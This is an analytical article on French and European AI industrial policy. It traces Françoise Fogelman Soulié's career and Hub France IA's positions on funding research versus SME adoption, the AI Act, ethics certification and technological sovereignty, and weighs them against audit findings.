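# Françoise Fogelman Soulié and Hub France IA on French and European AI industry policy

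## Françoise Fogelman Soulié, Hub France IA and the policies they comment on

Françoise Fogelman Soulié is a French computer scientist who has worked on neural networks since the mid-1980s. She taught at the University of Paris-Orsay, moved into software and consulting firms, and later co-founded Hub France IA, a non-profit association that promotes the use of artificial intelligence in French companies and public bodies. She is its scientific adviser. Her name also appears as Françoise Soulié-Fogelman and Françoise Soulié.

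Fogelman Soulié and Hub France IA take part in a long-running industrial policy debate about which companies should receive public money for AI, whether Europe can keep up with the United States and China, and what EU regulation costs the firms that must comply with it. Much of what they have argued responds to the Villani report of 2018, the national strategy that grew out of it, the guidelines of an EU expert group on which she sat, and the EU's AI Act of 2024.

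### From Orsay to industry

Fogelman Soulié trained at the École Normale Supérieure and earned her doctorate at Grenoble. As a professor at Orsay, she supervised 20 doctoral theses on neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples by adjusting the strength of the links between many simple units. The fullest account of her later career accompanies her interview with the journalist Jennifer Schenker, The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week* (2018).

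Her startup, Mimetics, used neural networks to recognise printed characters. She then led data mining in a group at the IT-services company Atos, and became a partner at the consultancy Business & Décision, where she set up the customer-relationship unit. At KXEN, a maker of data-mining software, she was vice-president for innovation until SAP bought the company. She later worked for TeraLab, the big-data platform of the Institut Mines-Télécom, and headed the data science team at Tianjin University's School of Computer Software in China.

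She spent most of her career after Orsay getting companies to use data-analysis methods. By the time of the interview she also ran her own consultancy, Soulié Data Conseil. Her experience makes her account of what companies find difficult more credible, though she also had services to sell them.

The Innovator was already describing the Tianjin post as a past one in July 2018, but an undated OECD profile, *Françoise Soulie Fogelman*, describes it in the present tense. The profile also carries the label of the Global Partnership on AI, which governments launched only in 2020, so its Tianjin line is probably left over from an older biography.

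The interview also describes Yann LeCun, later Facebook's chief AI scientist, as one of her doctoral students. This looks wrong, or at least imprecise. LeCun received his doctorate in 1987 from a different university, Pierre et Marie Curie in Paris, and biographies usually name Maurice Milgram as his supervisor. He and Fogelman Soulié published together in the 1980s, which may explain the claim.

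She took on policy posts late in her career. In 2018 she joined the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI. A speaker profile for a June 2022 event, *Ms Françoise Soulié*, describes her work for Hub France IA as fostering AI projects in smaller companies. It also lists her as co-chair of working groups at Campus Cyber, a French cybersecurity centre, and at the Global Partnership on AI, an international body of governments and experts that has since partnered with the OECD. Her group at the Global Partnership also worked on AI in smaller companies. She remains active in Hub France IA. The association's newsletter *Retour sur l'AI Action Summit 2025* (2025) reports that she chaired a panel in February 2025 on what might come after large language models.

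### What Hub France IA is and whom it represents

Hub France IA dates from 2017. In *Fédérer les acteurs français de l'IA* (2023), it says it aims to speed up the development and adoption of AI that is "responsible, ethical and sovereign". "Sovereign" here roughly means that France and Europe should not depend on foreign suppliers.

Hub France IA has grown quickly, although its own membership counts are inconsistent. At the end of 2023 it claimed more than 130 members. Its later slide deck, *Uniting the national AI ecosystem*, gives more than 300 for 2025. Its undated home page, *Federating French AI players*, lists "200+" member organisations and "800+" members, and the larger number presumably includes individuals or partners.

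Hub France IA's members include large and small companies, startups, software publishers, IT-services firms, investment funds, consultancies, law firms, local authorities, government services, laboratories and schools. The association's list of member types does not include trade unions or consumer groups.

Hub France IA does much of its work in working groups, and had more than ten in 2025. Some deal with a sector or business function, such as health, transport or human resources, and others with a cross-cutting subject, such as cybersecurity, generative AI or the AI Act. Members compare experience and write guides or position papers together. The association relies on a scientific committee and outside experts for what it calls neutrality and rigour.

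The public record of Hub France IA's finances is thin and old. LobbyFacts' *Hub France IA*, an entry on a website that republishes data from the EU's register of lobbyists, records the association's declaration that all its funding in 2020 came from its members' private money. For 2019, the association declared lobbying costs of €9,999 and six people sharing the equivalent of one and a half full-time jobs, which is a tiny operation by Brussels standards. It still had early access to the Commission, meeting Andrus Ansip, then the vice-president in charge of the digital single market, in February 2018.

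The declaration may not describe the association's income today, because its role has changed. By 2023 it was advising the state's national AI coordinator. Its plan for 2024 included running Pack IA, a scheme that helps companies adopt AI, and contributing to IA Booster, a state programme with the same purpose. Hub France IA also lists lobbying the EU institutions and the French president's office among its activities. It co-founded an association, the European AI Forum, partly to convey its views on the AI Act to members of parliament.

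Hub France IA is therefore an interested party with real expertise. Nearly all its members gain if more organisations buy and use AI, and the association helps to run programmes of the kind it recommends. Its members' interests differ more on regulation. A startup that sells a hiring tool would like fewer obligations, but a large employer that buys the tool may prefer its supplier to have strict ones.

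Few statements are Fogelman Soulié's alone. In the 2018 interview she gives her own view. The association publishes the papers that name her among several contributors as its collective position, and a reader cannot tell which sentences she wrote or would defend. The texts of the Expert Group and the Global Partnership require the same caution in attributing views to her.

### The Villani report

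France had already tried to write an AI strategy under President François Hollande. In less than two months, 17 working groups produced some fifty proposals, which the government presented in *La stratégie IA en France* (Ministère de l'Enseignement supérieur et de la Recherche, 2017). Cédric Villani, a mathematician, sat on the steering committee. After the change of government, the new prime minister, Édouard Philippe, asked Villani, by then a member of parliament, to start again. Villani worked on the mission from September 2017 to March 2018 and published a report whose title translates as "giving meaning to artificial intelligence" (Villani, 2018).

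According to the official summary, DREETS Centre-Val de Loire's *Le rapport Villani en 10 pages* (2018), Villani starts from the view that France and Europe need their own approach to AI, beginning with data, and will not necessarily win a place in the field by building a "European Google". A few very large companies hold most of the data AI systems learn from. Villani wanted the state to act as a trusted intermediary and encourage other companies to pool their data. In some cases, he wanted it to compel private holders to open data of general interest. Smaller companies and public researchers would benefit most.

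He also advised concentrating public effort on health, the environment, transport, and defence and security, all fields where the state already has influence, rather than spreading money thinly. Each field would get a shared platform offering data, software and computing power. Companies could try out new products in "innovation sandboxes", where the authorities would temporarily relax some rules and help them understand the rest. Villani also proposed a single information desk for firms that might buy AI but did not know where to begin.

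The main research proposal was a network of interdisciplinary institutes called 3IAs. Villani described them as "free zones" for AI, with far less paperwork and substantial salary supplements, because American companies were hiring away French researchers. He also wanted to double starting salaries in public research, build a supercomputer for AI work and triple the number of people trained in AI within three years.

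The chapter on ethics deals with everyday algorithms and leaves aside what the summary calls speculation about existential threats. Villani recommended that sworn public experts be able to audit an algorithm and its data, that developers assess discrimination risks before release, and that France create a national ethics committee.

### The three phases of the national strategy

President Emmanuel Macron announced the national AI strategy in March 2018, based on Villani's work. *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), by the Cour des comptes, the state auditor, is the most careful account of what followed and the source of the budget figures below.

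| Phase | Period | Main aim | State money first planned | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2018–2022 | Research | €1.53 billion | €1.27 billion committed |
| Second | Announced November 2021, mostly under way from 2023 to 2025 | Spreading AI through the economy | €1.5 billion | €1.06 billion programmed, of which €830 million committed and €289 million paid by June 2025 |
| Third | From February 2025 | Computing power, talent, wider use, trustworthy AI | Announced measure by measure | Under way |

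In the first phase, research received €588 million, close to half the total, and defence and security received €366 million. The economy budget received €114 million, against the €390 million first planned, and higher education below doctoral level received none of its planned €128 million. The second phase had a different aim but a similar budget, with 65% going to research and higher education and 1%, or €10 million, to the adoption of AI by companies. The auditors concluded that the strategy had done much more for research than for the spread of AI.

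Other sources give different totals, such as the €1.85 billion for the first phase in the OECD's database entry, *National Strategy on AI* (2025). Much of the difference probably comes from what each total includes, because the state drew on many existing funds and officials struggled to say afterwards how much of the general funding had gone to AI. The Cour des comptes describes its figures as approximations, but they are safer to use because they reflect money the state actually committed.

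Policy in the third phase focuses more on users. The July 2025 plan "Osez l'IA" ("dare to use AI") aims for every large French group, 80% of smaller companies and half of the very smallest to use AI by 2030. The largest new instrument for applications is "Pionniers de l'IA", a €100 million call for ambitious projects. It opened in September 2025, and the French government's *France 2030* (2026) announced 28 further winners in June 2026.

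That same month, Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu promised €655 million for AI (Asharq Al-Awsat, *France to Invest €655 Mln in AI, Set Up Common Chatbot*). In a written question to the government, *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*, opposition MP Antoine Valentin links the sum to the France 2030 investment plan and not to a particular phase of the strategy. He also complains that the post of national AI coordinator was vacant from July 2025 to March 2026.

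### The High-Level Expert Group

While France was starting its first phase, the European Commission was looking for a policy of its own. In June 2018 it appointed 52 experts, including Fogelman Soulié, from companies, universities and civil society. The group produced two main texts in 2019, which the Commission credits with shaping its later legislation.

The *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* define trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and technically robust, and set seven requirements for it. People should be able to understand a system well enough to oversee and overrule it (human agency and oversight). It should work reliably and withstand attack (technical robustness and safety). It should protect personal data and use good-quality data (privacy and data governance). Users should know that they are dealing with AI, and its decisions should be traceable and explainable (transparency).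 The system should not discriminate, and people with disabilities should be able to use it (diversity, non-discrimination and fairness). Its makers should consider its effects on society and the environment (societal and environmental well-being). Someone must answer for its results, and there must be audits and a means of redress (accountability).

The guidelines were not binding, so a company could ignore them or announce that it had adopted them without changing anything. In 2020 the group added a checklist that developers could use to assess their own systems. The group's mandate ended that July.

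The second text, the *Policy and Investment Recommendations*, is closer to Fogelman Soulié's subject. Its 33 recommendations cover what AI should do for citizens, companies, public services and research, and then the data and computing infrastructure, skills, suitable regulation and investment that Europe needs to achieve this.

### How the AI Act sorts systems by risk

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, made several of the seven requirements legal duties. It regulates AI mainly by what people use it for. It bans a few practices, such as scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment, and allows high-risk systems under strict conditions. People must be told when they are dealing with a chatbot or an AI-generated image. Most other software, such as spam filters, faces almost no new obligations. Separate rules for general-purpose AI, meaning models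 that can serve many uses, include duties to document the model and publish a summary of its training data.

A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or is itself such a product, as many medical devices are. It is also high-risk if its use appears on a list of sensitive areas that includes education, credit and employment. For example, a startup's software that ranks job applicants by their CVs is high-risk because recruitment is on the list. An exception covers tools that perform only a narrow procedural task, such as converting CVs to a common format, but it never covers systems that profile people, as a ranking tool does.

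Under the Act, the startup is the "provider" and has most of the obligations. It must identify and reduce risks, such as the software marking down women because past recruiters did. It must check that its training data are relevant and sufficiently representative, and look for bias in them. The software must keep logs automatically and be suitably accurate and secure. The startup must give employers instructions that explain the software's limits, and recruiters must be able to disregard its ranking. The startup must also write technical documentation and run a quality-management system.

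Before selling the system, the startup must complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets all these requirements. For a hiring tool, the provider does this check itself, without an outside body. If the system follows a harmonised standard, a European technical norm, the law presumes that it meets the requirements that the standard covers. The startup then signs a declaration, adds the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database. After the sale, it must keep monitoring how the software performs and report serious incidents. The employer, as "deployer", has fewer duties. It must follow the instructions, assign a competent person to oversee the tool, and tell applicants that it is using the tool.

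The association set out its position on the Act in February 2023, while the EU institutions were still negotiating the text. Under the law they adopted, the high-risk duties were to apply from August 2026 to uses such as hiring. The AI omnibus, an amending law that the European Parliament voted on in June 2026, postpones these duties.

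## The case for bringing AI to smaller companies as well as funding research

Fogelman Soulié gave her interview to The Innovator in July 2018, four months after President Macron launched a national AI strategy centred on research. She complained that the state had no clear plan for getting AI into companies, and that its usual funding methods would miss the companies that most needed help. She did not want France to fund less research.

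Fogelman Soulié worried more about medium-sized companies than about startups or large groups. She said medium-sized companies are the majority of European business and have no technical skills in AI. Those skills could help them improve their processes, and companies that lack them might not survive against competitors that use AI. Startups probably have the technology but may lack funding, she said, while large groups do not always employ the right experts but have ways to get them.

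Public programmes have trouble reaching smaller companies. Fogelman Soulié thinks most probably have no idea what AI is and would take an interest only if it quickly improved their profits. They do not come to the sessions where Hub France IA helps large corporate groups plan, and "they are not going to fill out thick application documents". Calls for proposals therefore tend to reward companies that already have staff to write applications.

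To show what was at stake, she said that SMEs provide about 70% of French jobs. Official statistics support that figure only if mid-caps are included; firms with fewer than 250 employees have roughly half of private-sector employees. In 2026 she put the share at 80 to 90%, which is too high by either definition. Her argument does not depend on the exact figure, since half of private employment is still a lot.

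Asked about European research programmes, which critics had long called bloated, Fogelman Soulié said she wanted "lighter six-month projects, with sandwiches" instead of huge three-year ones. A funder would choose a team of five from a short proposal, rent them a room and feed them. Teams that met their objectives could continue. Many would fail, and the few that succeeded would get serious money. Venture investors similarly reason that when nobody can tell in advance which applications will work, trying many briefly costs less than committing to one for years.

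However, her proposal does not quite address the problem she identified. A medium-sized company with no AI skills cannot supply the five people, and short, staged grants suit startups and research teams, which by her own account already have the technology. She relied on the association to help the companies she worried about most get results "in a few months", and planned to start that work in the autumn of 2018.

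She has made few other public statements on the national strategy. The fullest is her evidence of 2 April 2026 to Opecst, the French parliament's office for assessing science and technology (*Compte rendu n° 222*, 2026). By then she thought startups' main difficulty was finding customers in France, because public bodies and large groups do not organise their purchasing in a way that makes it easy to buy from startups. Startups building generative AI also needed computing power. She now said that smaller companies could use many products off the shelf, but needed help to find the right technology, understand its costs and risks, and learn how to run a project. She also complained that French companies too often do not know about the European schemes open to them.

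### Advice, portals and a catalogue of suppliers

Fogelman Soulié had already worked on these problems at the Global Partnership on AI. According to the OECD's web page *Working Group on Innovation and Commercialisation*, she co-chaired the group with Laurence Liew of AI Singapore, and its job included transferring research results to industry, especially SMEs.

The Global Partnership on AI's *Innovation and Commercialization Working Group SMEs Committee Report* (2025), which the working group's own list of publications dates to November 2021, gives three reasons why so many smaller companies never start using AI. They struggle to find AI suppliers they can trust, do not know enough about AI to see where they could use it, and have no guidance on a strategy for adopting it. This account is broader than the one Fogelman Soulié gave in 2018, because a company with excellent engineers could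 still choose a bad supplier.

The committee's answer was an online portal that each member country could adapt with its own logo, images, information and layout. Suppliers would submit their products, and an administrator would check their quality and compliance with ethical principles before listing them. By late 2023 the experts had built a version called AI4SME. It is unclear how many companies used it and with what result.

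The French state has since taken up a similar idea. The 2025 plan Osez l'IA includes a catalogue of AI suppliers for SMEs and mid-caps. The economy ministry's business department, the Direction générale des Entreprises, issued the call for entries, *Appel à manifestation d'intérêt* (2026), with the association's support. It was open to French and European firms able to design, deploy and maintain AI systems for smaller companies. A catalogue could save a manager weeks of searching. But the association's members include firms that sell AI, so buyers will want to know who decides which products to include.

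In the *Osez l'IA* plan, French ministers also promised local "AI ambassadors" to explain the technology and an online academy with courses for everyone from craftsmen to large companies. Both address Fogelman Soulié's point that smaller companies will not come looking for a programme.

The closest thing to a test of her approach is Pack IA, which the association runs with the Île-de-France region around Paris. It had helped 100 firms by early 2024. At the 2026 hearing, she told Opecst that the association's programme with the region, evidently Pack IA, had carried out 150 projects in about three years. She said that only three had failed, and that all the others were in use and brought the company a measurable benefit. One project dealt with supermarket machines that shred plastic bottles and often jam. A technician used to drive out to repair them, but with remote monitoring, the shop's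 staff can now be guided through the repair.

A failure rate of 2% is remarkably low, especially compared with the 2018 model, in which most projects were expected to fail. Pack IA probably does a different kind of work. If the bottle machines are typical, it applies known techniques to familiar problems, whereas the six-month projects were meant to discover new applications. The success rate also comes from an organisation that runs the scheme, and without a comparison group nobody can tell how many of the companies would have managed alone. Even if all 150 projects were worth doing, they are few for a country with well over 100,000 companies between micro-firms and large groups in size.

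### What the auditors found

Fogelman Soulié was right about where the money would go. Research received the largest share in each of the strategy's first two phases, and only 1% of the second phase's budget went to helping companies adopt AI.

That 1% paid for IA Booster, a programme run by the public investment bank Bpifrance. The Cour des comptes described its three steps. More than 20,000 people took part in webinars and online courses, and nearly 1,000 companies completed an online self-assessment. About 700 SMEs and mid-caps then paid for a diagnosis of their data and possible uses of AI, which normally took two to three months. Every diagnosis identified simple, inexpensive uses. About 120 companies went on to buy help with choosing a product and planning its introduction. A fourth step was planned, in which advisers would help a company try out its chosen system, but there was no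 money for it.

Getting from an intention to a project ready to start took eight to ten months, so even a programme designed for smaller companies did not deliver the results "in a few months" that Fogelman Soulié had hoped for. Hundreds of SMEs did pay part of the cost of a diagnosis, which qualifies her claim that they will not apply for support. They seem more willing to buy a subsidised service than to compete for a grant.

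Officials cut the planned budget for IA Booster from €25 million to €10 million in 2023. They thought the money would do more for the economy in promising French AI startups, whose products could spread quickly to many customers. The national AI coordinator's office later judged the programme's results mixed. One-to-one advice is hard to expand, and the office doubted that the programme corrected a real market failure. If AI pays for itself, a company should be willing to buy advice at full price. The auditors were more favourable and thought participants would not otherwise have begun such structured planning so quickly. Both views could be correct, because a programme can help its participants and still be too expensive to offer to everyone.

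The auditors also confirmed Fogelman Soulié's warning about slow procedures, although these hurt research more than smaller companies. The state announced its main research scheme, the IA Clusters, in November 2021 but committed the first money only at the end of 2024, two years after universities submitted their bids. Any investment decision above €15 million needed approval from a committee of senior officials and then from the prime minister, which took several months. By June 2025, the state had paid out only 26% of the second-phase money it had committed to research and higher education, while IA Booster had spent three-quarters of its small budget.

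There is less evidence on her idea of funding many small projects and expecting most to fail. In the first phase, the state supported about a dozen "Challenges IA", in which companies and public bodies posed a problem for AI developers to solve. The sponsors adopted the technology in only about one case in ten. Fogelman Soulié might accept that rate if the successes were valuable and the failures cost little. But the auditors blamed the low rate on the lack of any rigorous check on whether the solutions were robust. Her model depends on such checks, because the funder must know which teams deserve more money.

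The Pionniers de l'IA call comes closer to what she proposed. Projects go through a feasibility phase, then a demonstrator, then preparation for the market, and their funding rises as they show results. The Direction générale des Entreprises' *28 nouveaux lauréats de l'appel à projets « Pionniers de l'IA »* describes this as a funnel, with Bpifrance and the research institute Inria assessing the projects at each stage. The call has the checks between stages that the Challenges lacked, but it funds ambitious research and development in fields such as health, so it does little directly for a medium-sized company that wants to buy a working product.

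### The case for research first

Supporters of the original priorities can point to results. According to the Cour des comptes, more than 4,000 researchers in France worked on AI by 2025, the third-largest number in the world. The four 3IA institutes had brought together more than 500 researchers and signed over a hundred partnerships with industry. France had more than 1,000 AI startups, twice as many as in 2021, and they raised nearly €2 billion in 2024. Jean-Frédéric Gerbeau, Inria's deputy director for science, told Opecst that the brain drain had peaked around 2018 and had recently tended to reverse.

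The share of the startup boom that came from publicly funded research is harder to estimate. The 3IA institutes proposed six startups, but only three were created. Inria's Startup Studio, which the national strategy did not finance, has produced more than 60. Probabl, an Inria spin-off, is trying to build a business around Scikit-learn, a free machine-learning library used worldwide. Many other founders may have trained in public laboratories without taking a specific invention with them, and counts of startups miss that effect.

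Jean Ponce, a computer-vision researcher at the École Normale Supérieure, argued more generally at the same hearing that long-term research needs public support because companies exist to make money. He cited two inventions behind the success of deep learning: convolutional networks, which made computers much better at recognising images, and transformers, the design behind today's language models. These examples give his argument little support, because the first came largely from AT&T's laboratories and the second from Google. His argument is stronger for the training of researchers, since Yann LeCun, who developed convolutional networks at AT&T, had earned his doctorate in Paris.

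French researchers also took part in BigScience, an open project that built the language model Bloom. Bloom performed similarly to OpenAI's GPT-3, but nobody turned it into anything like ChatGPT. The auditors blamed the lack of strong leadership able to bring together a consortium of companies and enough money. Fogelman Soulié could cite Bloom as proof that good research does not reach the market on its own, but some AI products need large, long-term investment, which a few five-person teams could not have raised either.

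The auditors also found that successive short-term calls for proposals risked fragmenting French research, and they wanted universities to have stable funding over several years. But long programmes can miss changes in the technology. When officials and scientists planned a €73 million research programme from late 2021, they consulted widely but did not identify generative AI as a priority, and ChatGPT appeared a year later. A sensible policy would probably keep long-term funding for laboratories and use short, staged grants for applications. This is compatible with Fogelman Soulié's 2018 comments, since she objected to funding *only* research.

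### Whether ready-made tools have removed the skills obstacle

When she gave her interview, using AI usually meant training a model on a company's own data, which required clean data and someone who understood statistics. Alexis Bacot, who manages AI projects at the Direction générale des Entreprises, told Opecst that this has changed because pre-trained models already contain a broad base of knowledge. A company can start without its own data and add it later, and the same model can serve many industries. Gerbeau added that AI programming tools let companies produce software they could not produce before.

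AI adoption has risen quickly. Bacot reported that 26% of France's micro-firms and SMEs used AI in 2025, twice the share a year earlier. He put the rate for companies in general at 20 to 40%, with large ones somewhat ahead. *IA en entreprise*, a paper from the French think tank Institut Montaigne, reports a rise from 33% to 40% in one year.

The EU's official survey, which covers the use of particular techniques at companies with at least ten employees, gave lower figures for 2024, with about 10% of companies using AI in France, 13.5% across the EU and 20% in Germany. About a third of French companies with 250 or more employees used AI, compared with 9% of those with fewer than 50. The surveys differ too much to combine into a single trend.

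Public schemes are too small to explain the recent growth. IA Booster had advised about 700 companies individually, and Pack IA had advised far fewer. Cheap generative tools are the more likely cause. Many smaller companies have started to use AI without hiring specialists, which weakens Fogelman Soulié's original claim and makes her statement to parliament in 2026, that SMEs do not know what AI is, look too sweeping.

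A company may count as an "AI user" if one employee asks a chatbot to polish an email. Institut Montaigne argues that French companies are not behind in adopting AI and that their real problem is how well they integrate it. It cites a finding by MIT's NANDA project that 95% of deployed projects produced no measurable gain. By contrast, a 2026 report by the Sénat, the upper house of parliament, gives productivity gains of 20 to 40% on key processes in companies that deploy AI strategically. Neither figure is a good guide to results at a typical small firm, because the MIT study was small and companies that deploy AI strategically are likely to be the well-run ones.

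Fogelman Soulié attributes the failures to companies adding AI to their existing processes without asking what they need or involving their staff. Erwan de la Porte du Theil, who heads an AI association for smaller companies, told Opecst about managers who must choose alone among far too many products, often with advice from the people selling them. He cited a December 2025 Ipsos survey in which 30% of employees in large groups had received some AI training, compared with 16% in micro-firms and SMEs. Skills therefore still matter, but the scarce ones now have more to do with judgement and organisation than with building models.

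That makes her call for mass training reasonable, though the content would need care. Arthur Grimonpont of the French Centre for AI Safety warned at the hearing that training can become a way for AI companies to shift responsibility onto users. Training also dates quickly. He said that everyone had been talking about "prompt engineering" (wording requests to a model) two years earlier, but nobody was by 2026.

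Bacot gives the example of a waste company that spent €70,000 on an AI system for its sorting line and gained up to €750 a day from fewer stoppages and errors. At the maximum rate, it would recover its money in a little over three months of operation. The company may not need a data scientist to buy such a system, but a manager there has to recognise that AI could help prevent the stoppages.

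## How Europe could compete with the United States and China

Fogelman Soulié had recently taught in Tianjin when she compared Chinese and European AI policy for The Innovator in 2018. China had published its national plan in July 2017. She was impressed that the government began by stating where it wanted to go, rather than with a call for proposals or a promise of billions. Companies then had many ways to get very large funding, and students across the country suddenly chose to study AI.

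Fogelman Soulié thought Europe had good engineers and schools but no shared idea of what to do next. Even if the Commission found one, she asked, "who has the power to push it?" She therefore wanted groups of companies, such as Hub France IA, to form links across borders and complement the Commission's plans. She also wanted Europe to make its policy independently of the large American companies, because they are competitors. The Commission's High-Level Expert Group, however, included employees of Google and IBM.

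Fogelman Soulié exaggerated when she put China two years ahead, since the Commission published its first AI strategy in April 2018, nine months after the Chinese plan. Her point about power has held up better. *IA, Démocratie & Souveraineté*, the association's April 2026 white paper by Cronel, Epalle and colleagues, describes at least five French state bodies that share responsibility for AI, none of which has the authority to settle disputes between them.

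However, the United States leads the field without a plan like China's. More than 100 experts consulted by the Commission concluded that private investment drives the development of the most capable models worldwide, according to the European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings* (2026). Clear direction from the state may help, but developing these models still requires capital.

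### Ethics as a selling point

Fogelman Soulié also thought Europe could compete on ethics. She wanted Europe to have "an offer" as well as a law, meaning products with ethics built into their design and a label to prove it, similar to certification under an ISO standard. Buyers comparing them with American and Chinese products without the label would know which to trust.

This can work only if buyers value trust enough to choose or pay for it, the mark measures trust, and foreign rivals find the mark hard to earn.

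The evidence on buyers is mostly discouraging. Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, found that calling a car's AI "trustworthy" instead of "reliable" did not significantly change whether people accepted it. Their experiment did not test audited certificates, but *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) cites earlier work in which AI certification labels also had no effect.

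An experiment in *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) gives more support. Participants decided whether to rely on AI systems without knowing which were bad, and even partial information about quality steered them away from the bad ones. People evidently care whether a system will work for them, but they may care less whether it treats others fairly, which is a large part of what an ethics mark would certify.

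In *Trustworthy AI and the EU AI Act*, a market analysis for a European data and AI association, Byrne, Suárez-Cetrulo and colleagues (2025) found no independent data on the growth of trustworthy AI. They would like European companies to promote the idea that compliance will bring a market advantage, but they call it an assumption and say the outcome is uncertain. Even *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), which argues for independent certification, concedes that many buyers decide based on price, convenience, speed or brand.

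Engineers can measure some aspects of trustworthiness, such as how often a system fails or whether it makes more errors about women than about men, but someone still has to decide how large a difference is unacceptable. The main ISO standard for AI, published in 2023, avoids much of this difficulty by certifying how an organisation manages its AI, so it is not the product stamp Fogelman Soulié had in mind. Many interviewees in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) liked the idea of a central body issuing AI labels, but some feared that technical measurements would overwhelm or bore ordinary users.

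Her argument is weakest on foreign rivals. An American company can apply for a certificate too, and it must already meet the AI Act's requirements to sell a high-risk system in the EU. Cronel and colleagues point out that the large American platforms have the lawyers to absorb the cost of compliance and can even use it as a selling point. If certifying a product costs €200,000, a startup with 20 customers must recover €10,000 from each, while a company with 20,000 customers needs only €10. Europe could reserve the mark for its own companies, but it would then indicate a product's origin rather than how ethical the product was.

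The idea works better where buyers have to ask for proof. Hospitals and aircraft manufacturers answer to regulators for the systems they use, so they cannot choose on price alone. The 2026 white paper recommends certified, trustworthy AI for health, aerospace and energy as one of the few markets in which Europe could set the technical standard. This claim is narrower and more plausible than the one Fogelman Soulié made in 2018.

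### The 40 measures of 2024

Hub France IA published its industrial programme, *Intelligence Artificielle Générative*, in February 2024. The programme sets out 40 measures to make France and Europe leaders in generative AI within five years. The document does not name Fogelman Soulié.

It draws on a study of European startups published that January by the association with the German organisation AppliedAI and other partners. About 10.6% of the startups specialised in generative AI, and 17.5% of those were French. The startups complained mainly about the difficulty of raising money in Europe, complex regulation and the fear of it, and the price of computing power. They also had trouble using EuroHPC, the EU's network of public supercomputers. Startups everywhere want more money and cheaper computing, so the answers do not show how much of Europe's lag these obstacles explain.

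The association also observed that most companies that wanted to build on generative AI were choosing American suppliers, because their products were easier to use and very competitively priced.

Its programme therefore tries to strengthen both supply and demand:

- **Computing power:** simpler access to EuroHPC for startups, and incentives for European cloud companies to expand their capacity.
- **Chips:** in the medium term, a European industry that makes graphics processors, the chips used to train AI models, and the equipment to produce them.
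- **Open source:** support for software and models that anyone can reuse, to reduce dependence on a single supplier.
- **Public contracts:** a fixed quota for French startups.
- **Private purchases:** a tax incentive for large listed companies to spend 10% of their IT budgets on European products.
- **Data:** shared European databases for training models, with clear rules for paying authors and publishers.

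Others cover skills, energy use and compliance with the AI Act. The association estimated that several tens of billions of euros in public and private investment were needed, along with purchases worth at least as much.

The tax incentive is the largest proposal with a figure attached. The association expected it to direct about €10 billion a year to European suppliers, and modelled it on France's research tax credit, which refunds 30% of eligible spending up to €100 million. At the same rate, the new incentive would cost the state €3 billion a year, more than twice what it committed to the first phase of the national AI strategy. A company with an IT budget of €100 million would move €10 million to European products and get €3 million back. It would gain if switching cost less than €3 million in higher prices, migration work and lost performance.

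Much depends on what counts as a European product. Large French companies already buy from SAP and Capgemini, so if those purchases qualify, the state will pay for a lot of spending that would have happened anyway. If only AI products qualify, few companies could usefully spend a tenth of their IT budget on them.

A procurement quota has a less direct cost to the state. It gives a startup revenue and a well-known first customer, which helps it win others. It also addresses startups' difficulty in finding French customers, which Fogelman Soulié described to parliament in 2026. The association refers to the American Small Business Act, under which the federal government aims to give small businesses 23% of its direct contract spending. But EU law requires public buyers to treat bidders from all member states equally, so a quota for *French* startups would probably be illegal for most large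 contracts. The state would also pay more, or get worse software, whenever the best bid came from a bidder outside the quota.

Making chips would be far more expensive. Intel planned to spend about €30 billion on factories in Magdeburg, with nearly €10 billion from the German government, but cancelled the project in 2025. A European supplier would also have to design processors that developers wanted to use instead of Nvidia's.

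### From full sovereignty to chosen dependencies

Hub France IA welcomed the €109 billion that private investors had promised France at the Paris AI summit in its February 2025 newsletter, *Quelle energie a l'AI Action Summit !* (2025). A month later, it complained that most of the money for data centres was foreign in its contribution to a collective manifesto, *Manifeste pour la souveraineté technologique et l'autonomie stratégique du numérique* (2025).

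The manifesto treats sovereignty as covering everything from rare earths to software. It repeats the calls for European cloud services, public purchasing, tax incentives and open source, and adds a proposal to steer some of Europe's savings into AI. It also calls for "liberal protectionism", which means helping small companies establish themselves against much larger competitors. The association argued that the United States and China protect their own industries while Europe forbids itself to do so.

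The same manifesto shows how hard full independence would be. Its list of "sovereign champions" includes Konverso, a French company whose software agents can run on several models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet.

By April 2026 the association had changed its mind about the goal. Cronel and colleagues call total technological sovereignty a myth and argue that pursuing it would scatter limited resources. They estimate that the large American platforms spend $150–200 billion a year on research and development, compared with about €13.5 billion a year for Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. They accept that Europe will not be independent in chips or consumer cloud services within five years.

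Instead, they would rank dependencies by risk. Using an American video tool for an ordinary meeting is merely convenient, but handing the whole population's health records to a foreign system is dangerous. In defence, they would accept no dependence on non-European suppliers. For everyday uses, they consider it counterproductive to impose immature European products out of economic patriotism. They judge a customer's freedom by how easily it can leave a supplier, so they consider a company that can move its data out of an American service within a day freer than one locked into a French service.

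The white paper still proposes an industrial policy, in which European products would make up 20% of public purchases in critical digital markets. EU guarantees would support funding rounds of €50–500 million, where American funds now tend to take over. Public money would go to fields in which Europe can make itself indispensable, as the Dutch company ASML has done with the machines that chipmakers need to print advanced chips.

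This is a better programme than the earlier ones because it acknowledges that competing is not worthwhile in some areas. Its advice may be sound, but its sources have commercial interests. Most of the members who answered the association's questionnaire sell AI, and nearly all of them wanted public buyers to favour French and European suppliers. The white paper advises customers to make sure they can switch between AI models, and the project's main partner, Sigma Nova, sells a platform that lets them do so.

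Nothing shows that Fogelman Soulié contributed to either text. The association's pages in the manifesto name its managing director, Caroline Chopinaud; its president, Rim Tehraoui; and Yann Lechelle of Probabl. The white paper does not list her among its authors, reviewers or named contributors, though some people took part anonymously.

### What buying European would cost

If European products are more expensive or less capable, a preference for them could harm the companies that most need AI. The association's own evidence supports this concern. In 2024 it said that companies wanting to protect their data by running and adapting models in-house faced close to prohibitive costs. In the 2026 questionnaire, about 60% of respondents saw a conflict between competitiveness and sovereignty.

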